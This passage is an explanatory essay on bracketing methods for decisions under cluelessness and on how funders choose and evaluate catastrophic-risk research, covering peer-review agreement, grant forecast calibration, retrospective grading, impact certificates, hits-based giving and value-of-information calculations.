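Many people would donate to prevent malaria even if they had no idea how doing so would affect the world in a thousand years. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to justify this with two methods that leave out, or "bracket", the consequences about which a person is clueless.

Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. If a bednet clearly helps a child and nobody can tell whether it helps or harms people in the year 3000, the choice depends only on the effect on the child. Top-down bracketing instead finds the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the total effect is clear, and bases the choice on that total.

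The methods can disagree. Suppose a project is certain to save one life. It also saves eight lives in one of two towns and costs ten in the other, but nobody knows which town will benefit, and the evidence doesn't favour either. If we treat each town as a single beneficiary, the effect on each is unclear. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves out both towns and recommends the project because it saves one life. But whichever town benefits, the total is

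1 + 8 − 10 = −1

The project leads to one more death in every possible case. Choosing it violates statewise dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake because the total effect on everyone is clear.

The answer can also depend on how we group the beneficiaries. If we treat the two towns as one region, the region clearly loses two lives, and bottom-up bracketing rejects the project. According to *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), DiGiovanni had earlier been sympathetic to this kind of response but had doubts about it. One was that it gives little guidance unless there is a good reason to prefer one way of dividing up the effects.

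Both methods can also produce cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. A person with such preferences might pay for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for series of choices that avoids this loss.

Bracketing is a rule for making decisions, so it can't turn an unknown effect on risk into a known one. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours helping people in the near future over trying to improve the distant future. A reader commenting on *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, says that bracketing can also remove the value of information. This is especially a problem for research, because much of its benefit comes from better decisions later. If those decisions mainly affect people whose fate is unclear, a funder who uses bracketing will ignore that benefit too. The funder would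 still credit the sewage monitor with protecting patients from ordinary outbreaks over the next few years.

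## How funders choose research without a measured outcome

Foundations award grants every month without having settled how to measure which research most reduces long-run catastrophic risk. A donor who wants to fight malaria can read GiveWell's estimates of what different charities achieve per dollar, but no comparable evaluator covers research on catastrophic risk. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one donor gave this as a reason for not yet supporting such work.

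One sceptic argued that nobody can observe how far a charity has reduced the risk of extinction, so a funder can judge only people's track records and the quality of their reasoning. Someone who worked on pathogen detection at the Nucleic Acid Observatory thought this much too strong, because a detection team can get good feedback on earlier steps even though it can't observe the pandemics it prevents. The team can measure how much of a virus shows up in sequencing data when a given share of people are infected, test whether its methods recognise known pathogens without using data specific to them, and compare ways of preparing samples to see which yields the most human virus.

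The sceptic conceded that such results show progress, but argued that every step in connecting them to catastrophic risk is still a guess. A funder would have to know how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, how likely the pathogen is to be already known, how likely a better method is to catch a threat that would otherwise go unnoticed, and how much an early warning helps. A funder can therefore use the measurements to rank methods of detecting pathogens, but not to rank pathogen detection against AI safety.

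A guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on the long-term future, guessed that a campaign for AI legislation had a 4% chance of success and that the law would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. This gives an expected reduction of 400 in a million. The manager estimated that a year of research by an average participant in a training programme for safety researchers would reduce the risk by 1.6 in a million. The manager called both figures "terrible estimates", but thought that ten hours' work on each could narrow the uncertainty a lot. The manager also acknowledged that a badly designed law might raise the risk by five points. If one in six such laws did so and the rest lowered the risk by one point, the campaign's expected benefit would be zero.

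The lack of an evaluator also has practical causes. A few large funders with their own staff supply most of the money, and people who could evaluate projects well often prefer to make grants or do research themselves. Many people in the field are on friendly terms, which discourages candid criticism. One participant reviewed AI safety organisations for years, but stopped when the reviews had become a huge amount of work and it was unclear how many donors they helped.

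### Relying on people's judgement

Large funders mostly do what the sceptic recommended. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member typically spends one to three months investigating a possible grant, then makes the case for it to senior colleagues, who often decide within two weeks. Coefficient Giving doesn't require written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator asks for an update about every six months and reviews progress again if the grant comes up for renewal.

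Funders make limited use of explicit calculations. In a discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone from the fund guessed that its managers made rough cost-effectiveness calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* treats expected value mainly as a way to think about when a risk is worth taking.

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so a new team should start under a new name. Much of the remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much to trust each evaluator. Funders have used this algorithm to distribute over $100 million. It shows whose judgement each donor relies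 on, but it doesn't test whether that judgement is good. A reader pointed out that in such a small field, many applicants will be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

Relying on judgement can also make funders too cautious. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that when nobody can quickly measure a grant's progress, staff may recommend the grants that are easiest to justify instead of the ones they think are best.

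### Whether reviewers can pick the best applications

Government agencies usually ask several outside experts to score each application. Researchers have tested this kind of peer review on a large scale, and those tests are the best evidence on how well experts can judge research before it is done.

Reviewers often disagree. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all reviewers of an application give it the same score, and 0 if they agree no more than reviewers of different applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values between 0.18 and 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

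Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable. If single reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.9 takes 21. Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects from factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. *Registered report protocol* also points out that some disagreement is useful, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things.

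Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top-scoring ones.

The scores partly predict later results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. It found that projects with better scores did better, even after accounting for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

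Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 projects with scores in the best 20%. A randomly chosen productive project had only about a 54% chance of having a better score than a less productive one, compared with 50% by chance. Scores distinguished the top 2%, but carried almost no information about productivity between 2% and 20%. Agencies often set the funding cutoff between 10% and 20%, so the scores are least informative for projects near the cutoff.

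Chance therefore already decides many applications. Among 2,705 Australian applications for health research funding, panel members' scores varied enough at random that only 9% would always have won funding, 61% never would, and 29% sometimes would. Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the agency draws lots among the rest. A lottery saves reviewers from making distinctions they can't make reliably, and it also creates a comparison group.

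None of this evidence shows whether reviewers can tell which research reduces catastrophic risk, because the studies measured publications, citations and patents. A lottery among good biomedical projects wastes some money at worst. But if some applications could raise the risk of a catastrophe, reviewers would have to remove them before the draw, and nobody has tested how well reviewers can do that.

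### Forecasts attached to grants

When Coefficient Giving's staff investigate a grant, they often write down forecasts that they can check later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants in all the organisation's fields, from science to farm animal welfare, and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
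|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20% to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40% to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60% to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80% to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Except for the few predictions above 90%, the stated probabilities were close to the truth. But the average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that staff would have got by answering 50% every time. The score has three parts:

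miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 ≈ 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and its maximum here is 0.25. A resolution of 0.037 is useful but modest. Someone would get it by sorting the events into two equal groups and correctly giving one group a 69% chance and the other 31%. Prieto notes that most of the forecasts took only seconds or minutes to make.

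Most published examples of predictions about grants are about what a grantee will do or produce. Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) included a sample form with an 80% chance that a research institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by July, and a 60% chance that it would publish at least three papers on population ethics. Other staff predicted whether a grantee would open offices in more countries, or whether a trusted expert would call its work "very good" after two years.

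Staff have good reason to choose such questions, because they can score a forecast only if the event will clearly have happened or not by a fixed date. They could never score a forecast that a grant will lower the chance of a pandemic by one in a million. About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less. The published examples also mostly forecast what will happen rather than what a grant will change, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that the grants made a difference.

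Accuracy didn't fall for longer forecasts, perhaps because staff looked far ahead only when the question seemed easy. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, and Prieto worried that they might unconsciously favour themselves. He added that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event can be easy to predict but unimportant. Coefficient Giving closed its separate Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but its grantmakers still make predictions about their own grants. These predictions can show whether staff understand the people they fund, which matters a lot if the funder mainly relies on those people's judgement.

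### Grading old grants

Funders can also look back at what their grants achieved. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) graded 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. He searched briefly for each recipient's work, without consulting many other people, and compared what he found with the grant's purpose. He left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

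| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 17 grants with enough information met or beat expectations. The other six received more than a third of the money. A lack of public results didn't always mean failure, because when Sempere followed up on some of the cases, he found unpublished or hard-to-find work.

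One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at around seven cents a view. But he thought the main question was whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he couldn't measure that.

The grades measure how well the fund's expectations matched the results, not how much good the grants did. If one grant had produced 99% of the total benefit, the table would look the same. Sempere found the success rate slightly disappointing, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks. A reader thought the rate was high enough to show that the fund was taking too few risks. Recipients who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This is weak evidence for using track records, because the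 sample was small and one person did all the grading.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because a mistaken grade could unfairly hurt someone. Later, a critic examined a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. In the discussion of *Review of past grants*, the fund manager who had evaluated the application agreed the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. Another fund manager said recipients send progress reports every six months. A participant who had studied EA Funds, which ran the fund, had found no published assessments after grants ended.

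The same discussion showed that even a widely used project can be hard to evaluate. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One participant in the discussion found almost no lasting effect from the game, while a fund manager knew several people who had learned about AI safety from it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

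According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Sempere therefore graded fewer than 3% of them. Spending 2% of that money on assessment would have provided about $850 per grant, enough for a quick check of what each recipient produced. The new fund promises quarterly reports with impact assessments and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.

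### Paying for results afterwards

A funder could pay only for work that has already succeeded, instead of grading old grants. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes a way to do this with impact certificates. Someone with an idea for a charitable project sells shares in it to investors, who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the shares. The investors bear the risk of failure, and the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will work.

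The problem is that this can reward research that was dangerous but happened to go well. Suppose a laboratory needs $1 million for an experiment on a virus. There is a 99% chance that the experiment goes well and saves 1,000 lives, and a 1% chance that the virus escapes and kills a million people. The expected effect is

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,010 lives

A charitable funder has promised $5,000 for each life saved, which comes to $5 million if the experiment goes well. The investors get nothing if it doesn't, so their expected profit is

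0.99 × $5 million − $1 million = $3.95 million

Investors would therefore be eager to fund an experiment that kills about 9,000 people on average. Charging them $5,000 for each death would remove the incentive in theory, but they would owe $5 billion if an escape killed a million people, and they probably couldn't pay.

The charitable funder learns almost nothing about the danger from a successful result. If the chance of an escape were 0.01% instead of 1%, the experiment would save about 900 lives on average. But it would go well 99.99% of the time instead of 99%, so a funder who sees only the success can't tell which risk the experiment carried.

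One proposed solution is never to pay more than the project seemed to be worth before it began, which in this example is nothing. But someone would have to estimate the danger in advance, the kind of judgement the funder hoped to avoid. Another worry is that ordinary funders will already have rejected some of the most dangerous projects, so those left for this market may be worse than average. Defenders point out that investors in ordinary start-ups also have little reason to care about harm to others, and that the market's benefits could outweigh its harms.

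Conventional funders can misjudge researchers when they rely on track records, because a researcher who took a terrible risk and was lucky may look as successful as one who was careful.

### Betting on a few large successes

Many funders accept that most of their grants will achieve little. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and Coefficient Giving has no inherent preference between them. The Transformative AI Fund likewise expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing, and hopes that an occasional large success will make up for the rest.

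Coefficient Giving supports this approach with famous examples, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and the March of Dimes' funding of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. These examples show that large successes are possible. But like Project Hindsight, they start from successes, so they can't show how many similar bets failed.

Finding out whether the approach works also takes many grants. If one grant in 50 is a large success, there is a 63% chance (0.98²³) that a sample of 23 contains none. A fund with 820 grants should have had about 16, but it would still have to recognise them. Coefficient Giving's recent examples of success are in protein design, housing reform and the treatment of hens, where people can see the results. Its biosecurity example is a disappointment. Coefficient Giving supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after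 COVID-19, but most of the proposed government funding never came through.

Spreading money over many projects reduces the chance of achieving nothing. A funder who backs 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success. But if all 20 are pathogen monitors and officials ignore their alarms, every project will fail. A portfolio should therefore include projects that depend on different assumptions.

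Coefficient Giving compares its approach to venture capital, in which a few huge successes make up for many failures. The comparison fits less well for research that could cause a catastrophe, because an investor in a failed company loses only the investment, while a dangerous experiment can do harm far greater than the value of the grant. Coefficient Giving partly accounts for this by considering each grant's worst plausible outcome as well as its best.

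### Paying for a study before choosing

If two projects look similarly promising, the foundation can pay for a small study before choosing between them. The value of the information is how much the study would improve the foundation's choice, on average.

In the earlier example, the $2 million sewage monitor lowers the risk of catastrophe by an average of two in a million. Suppose the AI test costs the same. If developers use it to hold back dangerous systems, it lowers the risk by six in a million. If it makes them overconfident, it raises the risk by four in a million. The foundation considers these equally likely, so the test's expected reduction, per million, is

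0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1

Without more information, the foundation should choose the monitor. A third team offers to study how developers respond to such tests. The study has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, whichever way developers respond.

| What the study finds | Chance | Reduction from the AI test, per million | Reduction from the monitor, per million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
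| Developers hold back dangerous systems | 50% | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 | 2 | AI test |
| Developers become overconfident | 50% | 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 | 2 | Monitor |

With the study, the expected reduction is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 in a million, one more than if the foundation funded the monitor without the study. The monitor costs $1 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, so the study is worth up to about $1 million. A study that was always right would be worth about $2 million.

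But a study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing. Even after an encouraging result, the AI test's expected reduction would be 2 in a million (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4), no better than the monitor's, so the foundation would have no reason to change its mind. Before paying for a study, a funder should therefore ask which result would change its decision.

For this calculation, the foundation only needs to know roughly how the effects compare, not their true size. If all of them were ten times smaller, the study would still be worth $1 million, because the monitor would also achieve ten times less per dollar. But if the monitor lowered the risk by more than six in a million, it would be the better choice however developers responded to the AI test, and the study would be a waste of money.
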